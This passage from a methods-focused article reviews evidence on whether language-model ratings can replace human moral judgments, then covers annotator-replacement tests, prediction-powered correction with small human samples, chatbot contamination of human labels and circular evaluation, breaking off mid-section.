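Researchers could use a model's ratings instead of human ones to study what people consider right if the two reliably matched. The debate over whether they do began with *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The team took 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, from five published papers. People had already rated these scenarios. The team gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, 16 other scenarios as examples, then had it rate the 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The correlation between its ratings and the human averages was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

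Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because these judgments depend on features that the text states outright, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse when intuitions conflicted. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly. They concluded that model data should shift a researcher's prior beliefs only slightly.

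### Correlation and agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If *h* is the human rating of each scenario, *m* is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The correlation *r* uses only each rating's distance from the average of its set, and it divides out the spread. So *r* stays the same if a model adds a point to every rating or doubles them all. Suppose people rate five acts −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the ratings differ by 1.2 points on average.

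On 30 of the 2023 scenarios that Schröder and colleagues retested, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. But by their published figures, its ratings differed from the human ones by 0.9 points on average and were more extreme on 29 of the 30 scenarios.

A correlation of 0.99 is also easy to achieve on these 30 scenarios, because people considered every act clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would reach 0.99 without distinguishing a minor wrong from a serious one.

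Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues compared 940 people's moral ratings of 60 situations with predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to the university's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts better than people did, and bad acts worse.

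One model gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. This is partly because each human rating is the average of many people's answers, which usually falls between the points on a scale. But averaging doesn't explain why the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Three of the 2023 authors have since run a larger test with newer models. For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues had 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 scenarios. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.97. But Qwen-3-32B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had smaller errors, typically about 0.75 points compared with 1 point for GPT-5. Two random halves of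 the human sample differed by an average of 0.23 points, so sampling noise doesn't account for the models' errors.

The team also found that neither model rated acts significantly higher or lower than people did overall. This doesn't rule out the exaggeration in Grizzard's results, because a model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low can have an average error of zero, as in the example of the doubled ratings.

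### Rewording the scenarios

Schröder's team suspected that models matched people on the 2023 scenarios because similar sentences are common in the models' training text. To test this, they altered the meaning of each of their 30 scenarios by changing a word or two. They then warned 374 Americans that some of the behaviors might seem strange and had them rate either the originals or the new versions.

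They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. They describe GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model from the 2023 study, but that study used text-davinci-003.

The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points between the two versions, while the models' moved by 0.42 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.75 (GPT-3.5-Turbo), 1.18 (Llama) and 1.25 (Centaur). GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human ratings rose from 0.9 points to 2.8.

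| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Takes a shortcut in a marathon in order to win → runs the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

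Dillion and colleagues (2026) object that some of Schröder's rewordings barely make sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." Participants found Schröder's reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals, with average confusion scores of 2.70 and 1.45, and disagreed more about how to rate them. Dillion and colleagues therefore wrote their own 72 rewordings, which changed how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. People found these much less confusing than Schröder's (1.58), and the models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.89 to 0.95.

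The better result must come mostly from the scenarios, not from newer models. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, and its correlation was 0.53 on Schröder's rewordings but at least 0.89 on the new ones.

Confusion accounts for part of that difference. Across the four models Dillion's team tested, errors were 1.08 points larger on Schröder's rewordings than on the originals. The gap shrank to 0.63 points after the team controlled for how confusing people found each scenario. When they also controlled for how much people disagreed, it fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs, though, the confidence interval for that last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the gap could still be as large as it was without the controls. The team also acknowledges that people may disagree because a moral question is contested as well as because a sentence is confusing, and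 a moral corpus needs to record contested questions.

The four pairs in the table are clear, yet GPT-4o-mini missed the human rating by more than four points on each reworded version. Both studies' results probably arise because models do well when a changed meaning comes with clearly different wording, and badly when a scenario closely resembles a familiar one with a different moral. Schröder's team deliberately chose scenarios that closely resemble familiar ones, but a researcher's corpus may contain them too, since one word, such as "allergy", can change who is at fault in a story about a refused dish.

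### The same verdict with different motives

People also judge why someone acted, and a model's ratings can match theirs on the act but differ on the motive. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b from 2025.

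The models ranked Bauer's character across the four versions much as people did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller group and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger one. But each correlation is based on only four averages. Llama's correlation was 0.92, even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

The motives matched less well. The table shows how much ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, in the version that the smaller group read.

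| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Acted from concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People saw reporting the fraud as dutiful but not as a sign of greater concern for others, and it made them more suspicious that Bauer wanted to hurt the colleague. Every model treated reporting as a sign of concern for others. Rescaling the models' ratings to match human averages wouldn't fix this, because models and people draw different conclusions from the same act.

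The most recent evidence also comes from the whistleblower scenario. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave it to four Claude models from Anthropic, including Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Their ratings of his sense of duty were within 0.4 points of people's, except when he went to the press, when they were higher. Their ratings of his concern for others were 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people's on the six-point scale, so two more years of development haven't removed this difference.

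Wu and Shi also compared the reasons that people and a model give in their own words for the behavior of an insurance employee in a similar story. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on the version, said the employee wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues. This motive appeared in at most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. The model can identify malice when the story supplies a reason for it, but hardly ever does so otherwise. A moral corpus with rationales written by this model would therefore contain almost no suspicion of this kind.

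One possible explanation is that the model detects bad motives internally but has learned not to report them. To check, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, and compared each probe's reading with Gemma's own rating on a common scale. For self-interest and the wish to harm, both were similarly low, so the ratings didn't seem to hide a harsher internal judgment. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal readings. Asking a model to be more candid would therefore probably not lead it to attribute more malice. The researchers could run this test only on Gemma, because outsiders can't read the internal states of the Claude models.

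Both studies use stories about whistleblowers, who may get more sympathy in a model's training text than other people do. A similar test on ordinary conflicts between friends or relatives would show whether models' ratings are this charitable in general.

### The age of the tested models

Except for the study of the Claude models, the tests of moral ratings all used models from 2025 or earlier.

| Test | Newest model tested |
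|---|---|
| 464 published scenarios | text-davinci-003 (November 2022) |
| 60 situations | GPT-4o (2024) |
| 30 reworded scenarios | GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 (July 2024), and Centaur, which is built on Llama 3.1 |
| 144 original and new scenarios | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Whistleblower | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Whistleblower, second study | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |

No published study seems to have repeated Schröder's rewording test on a model from 2026. Dillion's team ran GPT-5 on those scenarios, but the 1.08-point gap combines its errors with those of three older models. A current model may well distinguish shaming an elder from shaving him, since GPT-5 already shows some progress on a related task. Its predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with the actual scores, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

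Phrasing can still affect newer models' judgments in other ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 for biases caused by the form of yes-or-no questions. One of the bias estimates for Claude Opus 5 was −0.32 with reasoning off and 0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting. A project that saves money by turning reasoning off may therefore get less reliable ratings than the model's best results suggest.

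### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulated participants comes from predicting differences between groups. In a typical survey experiment, two groups read different versions of a text, and the treatment effect is the difference between their average answers. If a model rates everything one point too high, the error cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

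In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments, with 476 treatment effects and more than 105,000 American participants. They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. *Nature* published a version of this work in 2026.

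*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data. But it was low for field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings, and for differences in how men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, responded to the same treatment.

The correlation of 0.85 has the same limitation as the 0.95, since it would be no lower if every predicted effect were twice its true size. Wu and Dreher cite the *Nature* paper among the evidence that models may exaggerate effects. In their own data, reporting the fraud improved ratings of Bauer's character, and GPT-4o overstated this effect by 85% and gpt-oss-120b by 112%. A researcher who plans a study around an exaggerated effect will recruit too few participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional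 to the square of the effect. If the real effect is half the predicted one, the study needs four times as many people.

Errors also don't always cancel out. GPT-4o-mini rated campaigning for wrongfully convicted prisoners almost the same as campaigning for rightfully convicted ones, so an experiment simulated with it would have missed a difference of nearly four points. Convincing individual answers don't prevent such errors, a point made in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). The 70 experiments covered social science in general, so they are only indirect evidence that models can predict effects on moral judgments.

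### Memorized scenarios

One general objection to replacing participants is that a model may already have seen the answers. The 2023 scenarios all came from published papers, but Dillion and colleagues checked whether their model had memorized them and found no sign of it. Schröder's team argues that a model can benefit from having read many similar scenarios without remembering any of them word for word. They expect models to generalize well to text that looks like their training data, but see no reason to expect the same for new situations that merely use familiar words.

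The evidence on new material is fairly reassuring. In the 2026 test, model and human ratings correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and only slightly less on newly written ones. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could be due to chance. The test also used survey answers on family and gender roles from 32 countries, published in August 2025, after both models tested were trained. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) correlated at 0.60 with the average answers in each country, and those from Meta's Llama 3.3 (2024) at 0.50. These correlations are much lower than for the moral scenarios, perhaps partly because answers about family life vary less than ratings that run from cruelty to rescue, which makes a high correlation harder to reach.

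Memorization therefore explains little of the match on ordinary scenarios, but it is still a plausible explanation for the failures on scenarios that resemble familiar ones and have a different meaning.

Schröder's team also cites a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input. The proof establishes that failures exist, but not how common they are in moral annotation. A researcher only needs a model to be right about her own questions.

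### Missing disagreement and flattened groups

A second objection is that models don't reproduce human disagreement. Dillion and colleagues wrote in 2023 that any language model can act only as a single participant. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a trolley dilemma with three options. Among the bilingual students in an earlier study, 26.9% would push the man, 34% would flip the switch and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. A dataset made from the models' answers would show unanimous support for an option that about two-thirds of the students didn't choose.

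Asking a model the same question many times doesn't help and can create false confidence. GPT-4o-mini gave the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners ten nearly identical ratings, which averaged more than five points away from the human average. A researcher who treated those ratings as if they came from ten people would calculate a standard error of only about 0.02.

Dillion's team argues that asking a model to answer as a participant is the wrong approach. They instead asked models to estimate the share of people who would choose each rating, or the average and standard deviation of people's answers. These estimates were usually closer to the real distribution of human answers than 500 repeated ratings from the model were. The best method varied by model, however, and Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

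GPT-5's estimates of how much people would disagree about a scenario had a correlation of 0.53 with how much they did disagree, which accounts for about 28% of the variation between scenarios. So a model can often identify a contested scenario, but not reliably enough to decide which scenarios need human annotators. GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings was even less useful for this, since it had almost no correlation with the size of its errors (−0.02).

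Another approach is to give the model a persona, such as a 34-year-old female student, and have it answer as that person. Dillion's team did this with Llama 3.3 and the profiles of 16,000 real survey respondents. Its answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the people it was imitating. Wu and Dreher's models also had personas, but a 15.7-year difference in the persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Wu and Dreher couldn't check whether age affected the real participants' ratings more, because the published human data doesn't include individual ages.

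Personas can also misrepresent the groups they are supposed to add. Wu and Dreher cite a 2025 paper by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, who argue that models standing in for participants can portray identity groups wrongly and make them seem more uniform than they are. In a moral corpus, that could be worse than leaving a group out, because readers can easily see from the demographics table that a group is missing but may not notice that the ratings attributed to it reflect a stereotype.

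Models may also be less accurate about some countries than others. Dolan (2026) describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of non-Western ones. In the family survey, errors divided less clearly between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1's errors were smallest for the United States, Italy and Hungary and largest for Japan, Greece and France, while Llama did best on India and South Africa. One good result in a country is therefore weak evidence that a different model will do as well there, or that the same model will do as well on different questions.

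### Whether a model has a view to report

A third objection would apply even if the ratings matched perfectly. A model doesn't belong to the population the researcher wants to describe, so its rating can only be a prediction of what people would say. In *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2025), Lin says it is an error to treat a model as the average human or to substitute model data for human evidence.

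The usual reply is that predictions of human judgments are useful even though they aren't judgments themselves, just as governments rely on forecasts of consumer spending. Dillion's team takes roughly this position in 2026 when it treats the model as a tool for estimating how people's judgments vary. This answers the objection as long as researchers label the ratings as predictions. They also then have to show that the model has a record of correct predictions on similar questions.

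*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), by Robert Long, N. G. Laskowski and others, replies to the 2023 study and argues that human subjects are indispensable. As Schröder's team summarizes one of its arguments, even if models imitated people nearly all the time, researchers would have to check each new result against human answers, and they could then have used the human answers from the start.

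The argument is strongest for small studies, because a project that needs 200 ratings and must collect 150 from humans to check the model saves little. For a corpus of 100,000 scenarios, a few thousand human judgments might be enough to measure the model's errors and correct its ratings statistically. But the average error on ordinary scenarios is a poor guide to the error on unusual ones, as GPT-4o-mini's results on the original and reworded scenarios show.

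Human judgments also change, and a model's ratings may not change with them. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison of 15 models with seven major social surveys that found the models reproduced trends over time poorly. A corpus of model ratings built in 2026 to record current attitudes toward filming strangers in public, for example, could instead reflect attitudes in older training text. Researchers could detect this only by collecting new answers from people.

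Models carry much less risk when people still supply the final answers. Dillion and colleagues proposed using them to refine hypotheses and pilot questions before a study. GPT-5 can predict which scenarios will confuse people, so a researcher could have it screen 1,000 draft scenarios, then rewrite the flagged ones before paying anyone to judge them. If it wrongly flags a clear scenario, she has wasted a few minutes of editing, but the judgments she collects still come from people.

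## Using a small human sample to check and correct model labels

Paying people to judge every item in a large moral corpus is expensive, but having a model judge them all leaves no human judgments to check its labels against. A common compromise is to have the model label every item and people judge a random sample. Researchers use this human reference sample, made up of judgments known to come from people, to check or correct the model's labels. Human labels in MoralChoice cost $3.40 per scenario. At that rate, labeling 10,000 scenarios would cost $34,000, while labeling 500 would cost $1,700.

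A researcher can use the sample to test whether the model agrees with annotators about as well as they agree with one another. If it does, she may use the model in place of another annotator. She can also use the sample to measure the model's average error and subtract it from her results. This correction works even if the model fails the agreement test.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure for deciding when a model may replace a human annotator. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining annotators.

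In the example of the guest who refuses a friend's dish, three annotators chose "bad" and two chose "OK". Suppose the model says "bad". If the researcher leaves out someone who chose "OK", the model matches three of the remaining four people and the left-out annotator matches one, so the model wins this item. If she leaves out someone who chose "bad", the model and that annotator gave the same answer, so they tie, which counts in favor of both.

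Over the whole sample, this gives the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, ρ_model, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model, ρ_human. The model beats that annotator if a significance test supports

ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.2 when they are experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

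Suppose that for each of three annotators, the model wins 15 of 100 items, the annotator wins 15 and they tie on 70. The model and the annotator each win or tie on a share of 0.85, so the model is within the allowance, but the p-value is 0.036, which isn't low enough after the adjustment for three tests. With the same proportions over 150 items, the p-value would be 0.014 and the model would pass. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found on real data that models that could pass usually needed 100 to 150 items when ε was 0.1. With three annotators, that is 300 to 450 human judgments.

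They tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some prompt. None of the datasets asked for moral verdicts. One came fairly close, since experts assessed replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support on Reddit. Every model did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive, but every model failed four of the ten questions, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

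### Replacing one answer at a time

Crowdworkers often label a few items and leave, so the same three people may never label the same 100 items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to this situation in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human answers per item, replace one with the model's answer and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most a tenth. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

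Omar's team ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets, including Scruples. Human alpha on Scruples was 0.38, so the limit was about 0.32. Replacing one answer in three with output from a Google Gemini model raised alpha to between 0.43 and 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra left it almost unchanged at 0.39, and six small open models lowered it to 0.27 or less. Scruples has been public since 2020, so some of these models may have seen its verdicts in training.

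Overall, models passed the test in 35% of model-dataset pairs, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then little agreement for the model to preserve. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

Neither version of the test protects minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the model that scores best on their measure always gives the majority answer. Such a model would call the dish "bad" every time, and the two "OK" answers would disappear from the data. A rise in alpha on Scruples may therefore mean only that the model gives the majority answer more often than a typical person does. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant in which a model also fails if it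 raises agreement too much. The largest Gemini increase, 0.07, would probably be too large to pass.

A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar's team pooled all the annotators. When the team tested 13 groups separately, defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Repeating this check on a moral corpus would require at least three annotators from each group on every tested item.

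### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

A model that agrees with human annotators on most items can still lead a researcher to a false conclusion if its errors differ between the groups she is comparing. Suppose she has a model judge 5,000 lies told to relatives and 5,000 told to strangers. People find both equally acceptable, but the model is seven points more lenient about lies to relatives. She would report a seven-point difference with a margin of error of about two points. Having the model label more lies would narrow the margin of error without removing the model's bias.

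In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

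Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a false difference for 26% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. They missed 32% of the real differences and reversed the direction of another 4%. The average error rate across hypotheses with and without a real difference was 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models. Even one task with highly accurate labels (an F1 score of 0.93) had an error rate of 50%.

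Part of the 31% isn't due to the models. Errors were most common near the threshold for statistical significance, where a barely significant result could easily lose its significance with a second batch of human labels too. But errors were also common far from the threshold. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better. No task asked for a moral verdict, and the researchers dropped items on which annotators disagreed, which are often the interesting ones in a moral corpus.

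The choice of model and prompt can also lead to false findings. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only the one that gives a significant result can support almost any hypothesis, even unintentionally. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the combinations before seeing any results and reporting all of them.

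### Subtracting the model's average error

Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the human sample to remove the model's bias from an estimate. To find what share of the actions in a corpus people consider acceptable, a researcher would:

1. Calculate the model's average over all the items.
2. Calculate the model's average error on the items that people also judged.
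3. Subtract the average error from the model's average.

If *f* is the model's label and *Y* is the human label (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable), then

estimate = mean of *f* over all items − mean of (*f* − *Y*) over the human-judged items

Suppose a model labels 10,000 actions and marks 62% as acceptable. People also judge a random 500 of these actions. In that sample, the model labels 61% acceptable and people label 54% acceptable, so the model overestimates the share by 7 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 actions is 62 − 7 = 55%.

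The result is one point higher than the 54% that people gave because the model labeled a slightly larger share of actions acceptable in the whole corpus of 10,000 (62%) than in the random sample of 500 (61%). This suggests that the sample contained slightly too few acceptable actions.

Even a badly biased model doesn't bias the corrected estimate, because the same bias is in both of the model's averages and cancels out. This works only if the human-judged items are a random sample from the same corpus. If people judged only ordinary acts, their answers wouldn't reveal the model's errors on unusual ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the model's labels must also be independent of the human sample. A researcher who rewrites her prompt until the model matches people on those 500 actions will underestimate its error on the others. Tuning the prompt on a separate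 set avoids this.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the model's labels / *N*)

where *n* is the number of human-judged items and *N* is the number the model labeled. Suppose the model is wrong on 95 of the 500 actions, or 19%. It accepts 65 that people reject and rejects 30 that people accept, which gives the net error of 35 actions, or 7 points. The variance of the errors is 0.19 − 0.07² = 0.185, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The margin is

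1.96 × √(0.185 / 500 + 0.236 / 10,000) = 0.039, or ±3.9 points

The 500 human judgments alone would give 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or ±4.4 points. A researcher would need about 630 human judgments to reach ±3.9 without the model, so its 10,000 labels are worth only about 130 extra judgments. (The formula treats the two sets of items as separate samples. Allowing for the overlap would reduce the margin by about a tenth of a point.)

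### When the gain is large

The gain depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary from item to item, not on the size of its average error. If the model in the example were wrong on 7% of the actions, always by accepting something people reject, its bias would still be 7 points, but the margin would fall to ±2.4 points. Matching that with human judgments alone would take about 1,600 of them. If the model were wrong on more than about 24% of the actions, the margin would be wider than with the human judgments alone. In the original example, labeling more actions with the model would hardly help, since even a million would give a margin of ±3.8 points.

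For ratings on a scale, a model can be useless in this formula even if it ranks every act correctly. In the earlier example of a model that doubles every human rating, the errors vary as much as the ratings, so the model adds nothing. Halving its ratings would remove the errors. Newer versions of the method use the data to find this kind of adjustment, for example by giving the model's labels a weight. Miao, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption-Lean and Data-Adaptive Post-Prediction Inference*, describe a version that they say improves on existing methods regardless of how accurate the predictions are. Such adjustments are useful for moral ratings because models tend to exaggerate them.

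Disagreement between people also limits the gain. If one person judges each item, a model that labels the dish "bad" will count as wrong for two people in five, however well it predicts the majority. Some of the 19% in the example could come from this kind of disagreement, which no model can remove. Five judgments per item would give a more stable human label but cost five times as much, so the method saves least on contested items.

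### Choosing which items people judge

A researcher may want more human judgments on some kinds of items than on others. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this as long as she draws items at random and knows each item's chance of selection. In its simplest form, the label for an item that people judged becomes

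corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection

and every other item keeps the model's label. Suppose she has people judge 20% of the family conflicts in her corpus and 2% of everything else. An error among the family conflicts counts five times, because it stands for similar errors in four other conflicts that nobody checked. An error elsewhere counts 50 times. If every item has the same chance of selection, the average of the corrected labels is the prediction-powered estimate, 55% in the example.

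Every kind of item needs some chance of being selected for human labeling, or its errors would go uncorrected. For a moral corpus, selecting items by topic or by how unfamiliar the scenario is seems better than selecting those on which the model is least confident, because GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings had almost no relation to its errors.

Baumann and colleagues tested this correction and a related one that selects more items where the model is likely to be wrong. Both reduced false differences to about the intended rate, but they increased the share of real differences that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly a result of reporting an accurate margin of error, since a study with a margin of ±3.9 points will usually miss a two-point difference. Using 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when the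 researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

Researchers therefore have to decide, before a project starts, how many human judgments they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this. According to the paper, researchers who plan as if model predictions were as good as human labels will collect too few human labels.

### What the correction leaves out

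Prediction-powered inference corrects a statistic but not the labels of individual items. The researcher in the example knows that people find about 55% of the actions acceptable, but she doesn't know which of the model's 6,200 "acceptable" labels are wrong. Her estimate is enough for a study of average attitudes, but a corpus that other people will use to train or score models needs a reliable label for each item.

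An average also doesn't show how divided people are. If people consider 55% of actions acceptable, they could agree about every action or split 55 to 45 on each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method also works for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and a researcher could apply it to disagreement too. She would ask five people to judge each of the 500 actions, use the model to predict how often people split, and correct its predictions against their judgments. This would estimate overall disagreement in the corpus, but the split on any particular action would still be the model's prediction.

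The corrected figure also describes only the kind of people who gave the human judgments. If 50 of the 500 judgments came from people over 65, the margin for that group would be about ±12 points with the correction and ±14 without it. Matching the full sample's ±3.9 points would take about 500 judgments from that group, and reaching the same precision for each of 13 groups would take about 6,500.

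### A human sample that isn't human

All these methods assume that people made the human judgments. If workers copied a share *c* of the 500 judgments from the same model that labeled the corpus, the model's error on those items would appear to be zero, so the researcher would measure and remove only a fraction (1 − *c*) of its bias.

| Chatbot share of the human sample | Measured error of the model | Corrected estimate |
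|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 55.0% ± 3.9 |
| 9% | 6.4 points | 55.6% ± 3.7 |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 56.4% ± 3.5 |
| One-third | 4.7 points | 57.3% ± 3.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 62.0% ± 1.0 |

The margin of error shrinks as the estimate gets worse, so the researcher would be more confident in a less accurate result. The effect would be negligible at the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found in ChatGPT histories from Prolific. Workers who used a different chatbot would distort the result less, to the extent that its errors differed from the first model's.

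The alternative annotator test can fail when annotators copy the model's answers. Suppose two of three annotators do this. When the researcher leaves out the third, the model matches the other two on every item, so it always wins or ties. When she leaves out one of the two who copied, the model ties with that annotator on every item, which counts as a win because of the allowance ε. The model would beat all three annotators, although only one of them judged the items. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

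Precautions against chatbot use matter most for these few hundred human judgments, because every model-made label depends on those judgments. The precautions also cost less for a small sample. A project that could never supervise people while they judged 10,000 actions could do so for 500, in person or over video. It could also reuse the judgments to test a newer model, as long as nobody had trained or tuned that model on them.

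## Scoring models against norms that models helped produce

When researchers test a model's moral judgment, they usually count how often its verdicts match the reference labels in a moral norm corpus and read the score as agreement with people. If a model supplied some of those labels or wrote the scenarios, the score partly measures agreement with that model. This is called circular evaluation when the model being tested, or a similar one, helped produce the labels or scenarios.

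In the example of the guest who refuses a friend's dish, three of five annotators chose "bad" and two chose "OK". Suppose a project saves money by using a chatbot's answer, "OK", as the reference label. The chatbot's next version then gets a point for also answering "OK", while a rival model loses a point for answering "bad", as most of the annotators did.

### Four kinds of circular evaluation

| Source of the reference labels | How it happens | What a high score may reflect |
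|---|---|---|
| The tested model | A project stores a model's verdicts and later tests the same model on them | The model repeats itself |
| A similar model | The labels come from another version, or from a rival model with similar training | The two models share habits |
| People whom the model influenced | Workers paste in its answers, or annotators see its suggested labels | A mixture of human agreement and copying |
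| Text from the web | Researchers collect norms from sites where both people and models write | A mixture in unknown proportions |

Scoring a model against its own labels measures its consistency. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that supplied the anecdotes in Scruples. When a model judged the same post again, it disagreed with itself 4 to 13% of the time, depending on the model. A model scored against its own earlier verdicts would therefore get roughly 87 to 96%, regardless of what people think of the posts.

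Even that score depends on asking in the same way. When the researchers moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict, a model's verdicts matched across versions only 67.6% of the time. (They had deliberately included many posts with the less common verdicts, which may be harder to judge consistently.)

### How contamination can reverse a ranking

If a share *c* of the reference labels came from one source model, then

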